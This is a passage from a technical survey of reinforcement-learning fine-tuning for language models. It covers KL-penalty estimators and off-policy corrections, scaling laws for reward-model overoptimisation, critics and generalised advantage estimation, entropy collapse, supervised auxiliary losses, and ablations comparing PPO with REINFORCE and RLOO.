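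k2 is less common, but it did best in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence became strongly negative and the gradients grew out of control. k3 was also unstable, while k2 remained smooth throughout training.

### Correcting the penalty for off-policy data

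All of these gradients assume that the learner sampled the tokens. If a behaviour policy $\mu$ sampled them instead, the score no longer averages to zero, so k1 in the loss now has an effect, but not the intended one. The reference policy does not appear in its gradient, and minimising k1 lowers the probability of the sampled tokens, which pushes the learner away from $\mu$.

k3 has a more dangerous problem. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.2, the learner has reduced it to 0.001, and a stale behaviour policy still samples it with probability 0.1. Then $w=200$, and the token's score is multiplied by −199. On-policy this would be tolerable, because the learner would sample the token only once in a thousand times. The stale policy samples it a hundred times as often, so its average contribution is a hundred times too large.

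*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects this by multiplying k3 by the importance ratio $\rho=\pi/\mu$:

$$\rho\,(w-1-\log w).$$

Here gradients must flow through the ratio, whereas the ordinary policy gradient treats it as a constant. The product rule then gives

$$\rho\,(w-1-\log w)\,\nabla\log\pi+\rho\,(1-w)\,\nabla\log\pi=\rho\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

The terms in $w$ cancel, which leaves the reverse KL gradient with an importance weight. In the example, the multiplier changes from −199 to −0.053. If the code treated the ratio as a constant, it would compute the forward KL gradient instead.

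The correction is exact for the token-level KL on the sampled prefixes, but the prefixes still come from $\mu$. Correcting them as well would require the ratio for the whole answer, which has high variance. DeepSeek's developers introduced the correction together with sequence masking, reuse of the sampler's expert choices and a rule for truncated sampling, so the model's results do not show how much the corrected penalty contributed. The developers used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and a generative reward model for general tasks.

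*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that all three estimators have biased gradients off-policy without importance weights, and that k2 is generally the least biased. It proposes k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. This gives a better estimate of the divergence on-policy, but the gradient still has k2's off-policy bias.

Even a biased KL penalty can stabilise training on stale data. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model asynchronously on Countdown, with verifiable rewards and three degrees of asynchrony. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. Using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, although both are biased off-policy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH showed the same pattern.

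### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

The main argument for a fixed reference is that a learned reward becomes less reliable as training exploits it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

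The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning with PPO, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A learner with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same distance.

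Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found no clear benefit beyond stopping the learner earlier. At a given distance from the starting model, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They tested this with one size of learner and proxy, and they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. They note that PPO's limit on each step slows the growth of the total distance, so their runs without an explicit penalty were still restrained.

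If the penalty only acts as early stopping, a developer could do without the reference network and choose a checkpoint by human evaluation instead. The penalty still makes it harder to train past the peak in the gold score between evaluations, but a developer cannot locate that peak from $\beta$, so a run with a penalty needs the same evaluation.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The same formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

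Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a learner to move. In their model, each answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

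where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify a budget about 2.3 larger, measured in natural logarithms.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. In these tests, the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the result can guide the size of the budget but not the choice of $\beta$ in PPO.

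A KL budget also gives little protection if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, a problem that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines. Suppose the reference policy produces a worthless answer with probability one in a million, but the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that produces this answer 1% of the time raises the average reward by 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the errors were normally distributed, an answer this rare would be overrated by about five standard deviations, and producing it 1% of the time would raise the average by only 0.05 standard deviations. Capping the reward would address enormous errors more directly than raising $\beta$.

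### Training without a reference penalty

*DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty when training models to produce long chains of reasoning. These models have to move far from their starting point, which the penalty would discourage. DAPO also uses a verifiable reward, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the model has less to exploit.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also sets the penalty to zero in both the reward and the loss for its main experiments on mathematics. DeepSeek's developers found that mathematics benefits from a weak penalty or none, while other domains benefit from different strengths. They train on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, so using one coefficient would work poorly for some of the data.

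The argument for dropping the penalty does not apply to training on human preferences. A model trained on preferences usually starts with most of the abilities it needs, and the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that developers could remove the penalty here too, but only if they limit how far the model moves from its starting point in some other way.

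Some developers keep the penalty even when training models to reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that it kept answers varied and training stable over long runs, more reliably than DAPO's other changes and a higher sampling temperature. However, as the learner moved away from the reference, the penalty began to dominate the loss and updates shrank. *Scaling Up RL* addressed this by occasionally replacing the reference with a recent copy of the learner and restarting the optimiser. Zhang and Ba also needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights with verifiable rewards. Other runs have succeeded without a penalty, so it is not generally required.

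### A moving-average reference

Zhang and Ba replace the occasional reset with a reference that follows the learner gradually. After each update of the reference, its weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the learner's:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{EMA}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{EMA}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

To see the effect, suppose the reward gradient $g$ stays constant along one direction in weight space. Let $\alpha$ be the learning rate and $\lambda$ the sensitivity of the model's probabilities to changes in that direction. If the reference updates at every step, the distance between learner and reference settles at

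$$\frac{\alpha g}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda}.$$

With a fixed reference ($\eta=1$), the learner stops once the penalty balances the reward, at a distance of $g/(\beta\lambda)$ from the reference. With $\eta<1$, the reference keeps following the learner, so the learner can keep moving, but more slowly. The process is stable if $\alpha\beta\lambda<1+\eta$ in every direction, although the learner oscillates around the reference if $\alpha\beta\lambda$ exceeds $\eta$. The analysis assumes that the gradient and the sensitivities change slowly.

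Zhang and Ba also compute the KL divergence more precisely than methods that rely on one sampled token. Their top-k estimator adds up the exact contributions of the most probable tokens, usually 32, and samples one more token to represent the rest. The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with verifiable rewards to use a search engine.

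| Reference | KL estimate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (GRPO) | k3 | 31.2% |
| Moving average | k3 | 34.8% |
| Moving average | Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Moving average | Top-k reverse KL with an entropy term | 42.5% |
| Moving average | Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

The moving reference added 3.6 points, and the forward top-k estimate added another 7.5. The unbiased reverse estimate helped much less until Zhang and Ba added a term that moves probability from the most likely tokens to the rest. This term biases the gradient by design, so keeping the model's choices varied seems to have mattered more here than estimating the reverse KL without bias. Omitting the sampled token hardly changed the forward result, which was 42.2%.

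The gains were smaller on mathematics tasks, which also used verifiable rewards. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for GRPO. The moving reference needs no more memory than a fixed one because it replaces the frozen copy.

A reference model that follows the learner does not limit the learner's total distance from the starting model. It acts more like a slow trust region, which suits a reliable reward but gives less protection against an exploitable one. Zhang and Ba did not test a moving reference with a learned reward model, though they cite two earlier methods, TR-DPO and WARP, that used one for preference training.

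## Value losses, entropy bonuses and supervised losses

Besides a KL penalty, trainers can add a value loss, an entropy bonus or a supervised loss. The value loss trains PPO's value network. A well-trained value network has beaten group baselines on long answers, but a badly initialised one ruins training. Most recent systems leave out the entropy bonus because its coefficient is hard to set. Supervised losses help preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. They may also protect against a faulty reward model, but the evidence comes from methods that train directly on preference pairs, not from PPO.

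### How PPO uses a critic

PPO's value network is also called the critic. Let $V_t$ be its prediction of the final reward just before token $t$, and $r_t$ any reward given at that token. The temporal-difference error

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

is the change in expected reward once the token is known. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds the later errors to it, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per token:

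$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Suppose a three-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the critic's predictions before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The errors are −0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. With $\lambda=0$, the first token's advantage is −0.1. With $\lambda=1$, it is the sum of all three errors, 0.5, which equals the reward minus the first prediction. The critic is only a baseline in this second case, so its mistakes add noise but no bias when the data is on-policy. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the noise but lets the critic's mistakes bias the update.

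The value loss is $\tfrac12(V_t-\hat v_t)^2$, where the target $\hat v_t$ is the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. Many implementations clip this loss. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the new prediction clipped to within 0.2 of the old one. If the old prediction is 0.5 and the target is 1, a critic that has already moved to 0.8 gets no further gradient, but one that has moved away from the target, to 0.2, still does. Clipping has no effect on the first update after a batch arrives, because the two errors are then equal. *COPC* makes one policy update per batch and doesn't test training without value clipping. If its critic also makes one update per batch, removing the clipping would change nothing.

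The critic also takes up a lot of memory. A common mixed-precision set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, so a critic with 32 billion parameters adds about 512 gigabytes.

### Pretraining the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that ordinary PPO failed on long mathematical reasoning with verifiable rewards. Answers became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell. The researchers attribute this to starting the critic as a copy of a reward model and using $\lambda=0.95$ for both the policy and the critic, two practices carried over from earlier work.

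A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore rise as the answer gets longer, which makes the temporal-difference errors positive on average. These errors add up, so early tokens get larger advantages than late ones and training favours short answers. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 causes a different problem, because the weight of the final reward falls to 0.6% at 100 tokens before the end and to about $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000. At the start of a long answer, the critic can then learn about the reward only through its own later predictions.

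Yuan and colleagues' method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), first freezes the policy and trains the critic on the policy's answers with $\lambda=1$. During reinforcement learning, it keeps $\lambda=1$ for the critic and uses a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy. The table gives accuracy on AIME problems for a 32-billion-parameter model with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
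|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO, no critic | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ values | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The third row's scores on AIME and a science benchmark match those of a later test that set both values of $\lambda$ to 1. If the two are the same configuration, the 12.5-point gap between the third row and VC-PPO comes from reducing noise in the policy update, not from improving the critic's targets. For the policy's $\lambda$, 0.95 and 0.99 worked about equally well, and 0.9 gave 34.3%.

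The length of critic pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic overfits if pretraining lasts too long.

*VAPO* (2025) built on this recipe, also with verifiable rewards, and scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. Three repeated runs peaked between 60 and 61. Without value pretraining, the score reached only about 11. Replacing the value loss with group baselines is therefore much safer than keeping a poorly initialised critic, but it gives up the gain from a good one.

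### Correcting the critic for stale rollouts

In asynchronous training, a critic trained on old rollouts also learns how well the behaviour policy, rather than the learner, would finish an answer. Token-level importance weights do not correct this. In the example where only the answer AA earns a reward, the critic learns a value of 0.8 after the first A, but the learner's true value is 0.9.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced V-trace for agents that learned to play games from game scores. V-trace replaces the critic's target with

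$$\hat v_s=V_s+\sum_{t\ge s}\Big(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1}\min(\bar c,\rho_i)\Big)\min(\bar\rho,\rho_t)\,\delta_t,$$

here without a discount for later rewards. The two caps do different jobs. $\bar\rho$ determines which policy's value the critic learns. With no cap, it is the learner's. With a finite cap, it is that of a policy between the learner and the behaviour policy, whose probabilities are proportional to $\min(\bar\rho\,\mu,\pi)$. In the AA example, a cap of 1 makes this policy choose A with probability 0.8/0.9, so the critic learns 0.89. The other cap, $\bar c$, limits the variance of the product and affects how quickly the critic learns, but not what it eventually learns.

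The product is a weakness for long answers because, with both caps at 1, it can only shrink. In the 100-token example, a typical rollout contains 20 Bs, each with a ratio of 0.5, so an error at the last token has a weight of only about one in a million at the first. In practice the two policies are usually much closer than this, but answers are also much longer, so the final reward can still fade before it reaches the early tokens, much as it does with a small $\lambda$.

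Hu and colleagues' method, Coupled Off-Policy Correction (COPC), from October 2026, drops the product and weights each error only by its own ratio:

$$\hat v_t=V_t+\sum_{j\ge t}\lambda^{j-t}\,\tilde\rho_j\,\delta_j,\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\lambda^{j-t}\,\tilde\rho_j\,\delta_j,$$

where $\tilde\rho_j$ is the ratio limited to between 0.80 and 1.28. The advantage leaves $\delta_t$ unweighted because the policy update already multiplies token $t$ by its own ratio. Tokens with ratios outside the same range have no effect on the policy update, but they still contribute to training the critic.

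Because of the limits, the critic converges to the values of an intermediate policy, as in V-trace, rather than the learner's true values. In the AA example the value is 0.85, which is less accurate than V-trace's 0.89. COPC uses a weaker correction at each token so that the signal can travel through the whole answer.

The two corrections also affect each other. If the policy weight is wrong by $\Delta$ and the advantage is wrong by $e$, their product is wrong by

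$$(\rho+\Delta)(A+e)-\rho A=\Delta A+\rho e+\Delta e.$$

Because of the last term, the best setting for one correction can depend on the setting of the other. Hu and colleagues tested this at lags of 8, 12 and 16 updates. Widening the critic's range raised accuracy when the policy's range was narrow and lowered it when the policy's range was wide. They describe a narrow range as a stronger correction for both the policy and the critic. This is misleading for the critic, because a range of zero width would set all its ratios to 1 and leave it uncorrected.

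### Results for COPC

Hu and colleagues compared asynchronous methods on a 4-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems with Python and a 3-billion-parameter model answering questions with a search engine. The maximum lag was 8 updates for mathematics and 14 for search. All rewards were verifiable. In the search task, a correct answer earned 2.0 if the model had searched and 1.1 if it had not. Wrong answers scored below zero. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and seven search benchmarks.

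| Method | Critic | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Uncorrected | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | Corrected | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| DAPO | None | 46.4 | 41.3 |
| AReaL | Uncorrected | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC without the critic correction | Uncorrected | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | Corrected | 50.3 | 44.6 |

The last two rows isolate the critic correction, which added 2.2 points on mathematics and 3.8 on search. Most of the other methods collapsed late in training on search. COPC also deteriorated sharply without the correction but remained stable with it. On mathematics, COPC reached similar final accuracy at lags from 8 to 64 updates.

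The correction adds little time per step when training already uses a critic. On mathematics, a step took 239 seconds with the correction, compared with 237 for asynchronous PPO and 411 for synchronous PPO. These times don't isolate the time spent on the critic, because PPO has one too. Each task used only one model, so the results don't show how much the gain would vary with model size. DAPO beat both PPO and V-trace without a critic, so a critic is not always worth the extra compute in asynchronous training.

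### Why entropy falls during training

Espeholt and colleagues' training update for IMPALA combined the policy gradient with a value loss and an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_v\pi(v)\log\pi(v).$$

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the objective, where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, to keep the model from settling on one kind of answer before it has tried others. In the two-token example, the entropy is 0.50 nats for the behaviour policy, which chooses A with probability 0.8, and 0.33 nats for the learner, which chooses A with probability 0.9.

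Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain why entropy usually falls without such a bonus. If each token had its own adjustable logit, one policy gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ would change the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\ \pi(v)A(v)\big).$$

Entropy falls when more likely tokens have higher advantages and rises when less likely tokens do. The two-token learner's entropy falls by about $0.036\eta$ if only A earns a reward of 1, and rises by the same amount if only B does. A pretrained model is often right when it is confident, so most updates strengthen choices it already favours. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger for easier problems.

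*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a model with lower entropy tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set of answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the decline in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. With these tokens left out of training, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested.

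Even when rewards are random, the lower clipping limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it, as *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed in experiments with three seeds. This helps explain why DAPO's wider upper limit preserves variety.

### The relation between entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or code with verifiable rewards and no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy closely followed

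$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The formula predicts that accuracy cannot exceed $b-a$, its value when entropy reaches zero. Lowering entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 gains $0.54a$, but using up the remaining 0.1 gains only another $0.11a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about 1 percentage point.

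The fit is useful for forecasting a run, but it doesn't show that entropy limits accuracy. Entropy and accuracy both change steeply at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if something else, such as a shortage of suitable problems, caused the plateau. Cui and colleagues note that other models and off-policy data have shown different patterns.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives stronger evidence against treating entropy as a target. It compared several training methods, also with verifiable rewards, on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that preserving more entropy did not reliably improve accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the larger model trained with it still solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

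### The plain bonus and its alternatives

A plain entropy bonus is hard to tune because it pushes the policy towards choosing every token equally often. Entropy equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})$, so the bonus is a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, and in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, nearly all are wrong at any given position. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other baselines. A KL penalty towards the reference policy also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites earlier work finding that raising the sampling temperature only delays the decline in entropy.

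Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens that change entropy most. They subtract the batch averages from each token's log-probability and advantage, then multiply the two results. At the start of training a 7-billion-parameter model, the mean product was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov randomly selects a few tokens with high products and removes their gradients. KL-Cov ranks tokens by their product and, for the highest-ranked ones, penalises divergence from the policy that generated the rollouts. The next table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with verifiable rewards and eight updates per batch.

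| Method | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with DAPO's upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Both methods changed the update for at most 0.2% of tokens. Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. But Cui and colleagues found no consistent relation between the level of entropy they maintained and accuracy, so the gain may depend on which tokens the methods restrain.

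Neither method guarantees stability. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown to the token limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every answer then failed, so most groups had no differences in reward to learn from and Clip-Cov had no tokens to act on.

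*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a mask to restrict where the entropy bonus applies and an anchor to stop it from raising entropy indefinitely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* adjusts the loss weight on tokens with positive advantages as training proceeds.

Cui and colleagues' ordinary runs show what happens without any bonus: entropy falls to nearly zero and accuracy levels off, but it doesn't necessarily collapse. Training on human preferences usually keeps some protection, because its KL penalty already includes an entropy term:

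$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\big].$$

The second term of the KL penalty favours tokens to which the reference model assigns high probability, which avoids the plain entropy bonus's tendency to encourage nonsense. A separate entropy bonus is therefore probably easier to leave out when the KL penalty is kept.

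### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

Entropy and KL terms act only on the model's answers to the training prompts, so they don't directly protect abilities that those prompts don't require. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO training on human preferences made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation.

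Their remedy was the pretraining mix, the supervised term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(z)]$ on text from GPT-3's training data. It reduced the drops in performance on all of these benchmarks without lowering labellers' preference for the model's answers. The model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on the others. The mix required extra computation, since the trainers used eight times as many pretraining examples as rollouts. It also required access to the original pretraining data, which many developers who start from an open model do not have.

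A stronger KL penalty was not a good substitute for the pretraining mix. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply lowered the reward on held-out prompts. Removing the pretraining mix therefore brings back performance drops that the KL penalty does not prevent, and a developer will notice them only by testing abilities outside the preference data.

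### A supervised loss against a faulty reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, argue that a supervised loss can also limit over-optimisation of a learned reward. Their argument begins by choosing the policy that does best under the most unfavourable reward model that still fits the comparisons reasonably well:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

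Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ from a baseline distribution, $L_D(r)$ is the reward model's loss on the preference data, and $\eta$ sets the degree of caution. An answer unlike anything in the data can have a low reward without increasing $L_D$ much, so the policy gains little by moving towards it.

Under some mathematical conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places. For any given $r$, the best policy is then the exponential one derived for the KL penalty, which satisfies $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this removes the reward model. Apart from a constant, what remains to be minimised is

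$$-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]+L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi).$$

The second term is the DPO loss, which trains directly on preference pairs. If $y'$ comes from the preferred answers in the data, the first term is an ordinary supervised loss on those answers. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

They illustrate it with three possible answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a single comparison in which *a* beats *b*. DPO's loss is lowest when *b* has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between *a* and *c*, so the model can give half its probability to *c*, the worst answer. The supervised loss favours *a*, so the division is no longer arbitrary.

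Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on fixed sets of preference pairs. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. Each test had only 150 examples, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. RPO also scored higher on both chat benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale, it scored 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 for one model and 7.92 to 7.69 for the other. The clearest effect was that preferred answers had notably higher probabilities with the supervised loss than under DPO alone.

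Removing the loss slightly reduced quality in these tests, but none of them used PPO. The derivation also depends on the reward changing along with the policy. In ordinary RLHF the reward model is already fixed, so a supervised loss can keep the policy near good answers but cannot make the reward model more conservative.

### Supervised losses on the model's own answers

A newer approach applies the supervised loss to the policy's correct rollouts instead of human-written text. *VAPO* adds such a loss to PPO, and removing it lowered the AIME 2024 score from 60 to 54. This effect is larger than the one Liu and colleagues found, but the setting was different, with verifiable rewards and freshly sampled answers.

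The gain is somewhat surprising, because the loss contains no new information. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected supervised gradient on correct on-policy answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is the REINFORCE gradient without a baseline. The added loss therefore mainly puts more weight on successes, including tokens that PPO would clip. This could help when correct answers are rare, but by *UloRL*'s account it could also speed up the fall in entropy by reinforcing tokens the model already predicts well. *VAPO*'s recipe included DAPO's wider upper limit, which may have offset that effect.

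COPC, which uses several parts of *VAPO*'s recipe, has no supervised term in its policy loss. Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned both models on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Their results show that stable training on those tasks doesn't require a supervised term during reinforcement learning, but they did not test whether adding one would raise accuracy.

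## Which parts can be removed: ablations and simpler policy gradients

When rollouts are only an update or two old, trainers can usually leave out the importance weight, and simple methods without a critic often match or beat PPO. The evidence on leaving out the clip is mixed. Removing it did no harm in a study with a learned reward model and a KL penalty, but made GRPO unstable in a study with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The penalty probably explains much of the difference, and mismatch between the training and inference software may also contribute.

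### Taking PPO apart

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that PPO solves problems that RLHF mostly doesn't have. PPO suits agents that start from random weights, where one noisy update can ruin the policy. But a language model starts RLHF with most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In the paper's fine-tuned Llama model, after the first token of an answer, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had more than 90%.

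They tested this argument on Llama 7B, using a reward model trained on human preferences about dialogue. They first varied $\lambda$, the setting in generalised advantage estimation that trades noise for bias from the critic. Reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased to 0. They then turned off clipping for both the policy and the critic, and after that removed the ratio while keeping $\lambda=1$. This left an ordinary policy gradient with a learned baseline, which they call Vanilla PG. Neither change hurt training, and turning off clipping raised the reward slightly.

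In these runs, the clip was active less than 5% of the time on average across all models and datasets. However, the runs made only two updates per batch, and the clip can't be active on the first because every ratio is 1. If the average covers both updates, the clip could have been active nearly 10% of the time on the second. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems that make 16 updates per batch.

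### REINFORCE and leave-one-out against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues also compared PPO with two simpler methods that treat the whole answer as one action. REINFORCE used the average of past rewards as its baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) used the leave-one-out baseline, with two or four answers per prompt. With two answers, the RLOO gradient is

$$\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{2}\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2)\big),$$

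so the update favours the better answer over the worse one in proportion to the difference in reward. The reward $R$ includes the KL penalty.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to the reference answers in the dataset, in percent.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla PG | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
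| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO beat PPO in every comparison, but it generated two or four answers per prompt. REINFORCE generated only one and still beat PPO by 3 to 23 points. Generating four answers instead of two raised RLOO's average by only 0.6 points.

PPO may have done badly because of its critic. On Llama, PPO's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE. Yuan and colleagues later found a similar shortening in training with verifiable rewards and traced it to a poorly initialised critic and a $\lambda$ below 1. Vanilla PG also has a critic but uses $\lambda=1$, and it scored 20 points higher than PPO on Llama. A better-tuned PPO might have come much closer to RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues did not use human judges or study over-optimisation of the reward model.

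### Later comparisons

Many of these methods are nearly the same when the rollouts come from the current policy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO, GSPO and RLOO have equivalent gradient estimators on-policy, and that GSPO differs in what it clips once the learner's policy has changed since the rollouts were generated. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is an exception to this on-policy equivalence.

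Later work with human-preference rewards supports removing the critic, but it did not include PPO and so does not repeat RLOO's win over it. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with a reward model built from about 700,000 preference pairs. On a chat benchmark, RLOO scored 44.6 and GRPO 46.8, each with four answers per prompt, while REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one. REINFORCE++ replaces the critic by normalising advantages over the whole batch but keeps PPO's clip, so the comparison does not test whether the clip is needed.

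Hu and colleagues included PPO in a test on mathematics with Python tools, using verifiable rewards. A version of REINFORCE++ that also subtracts the group mean averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

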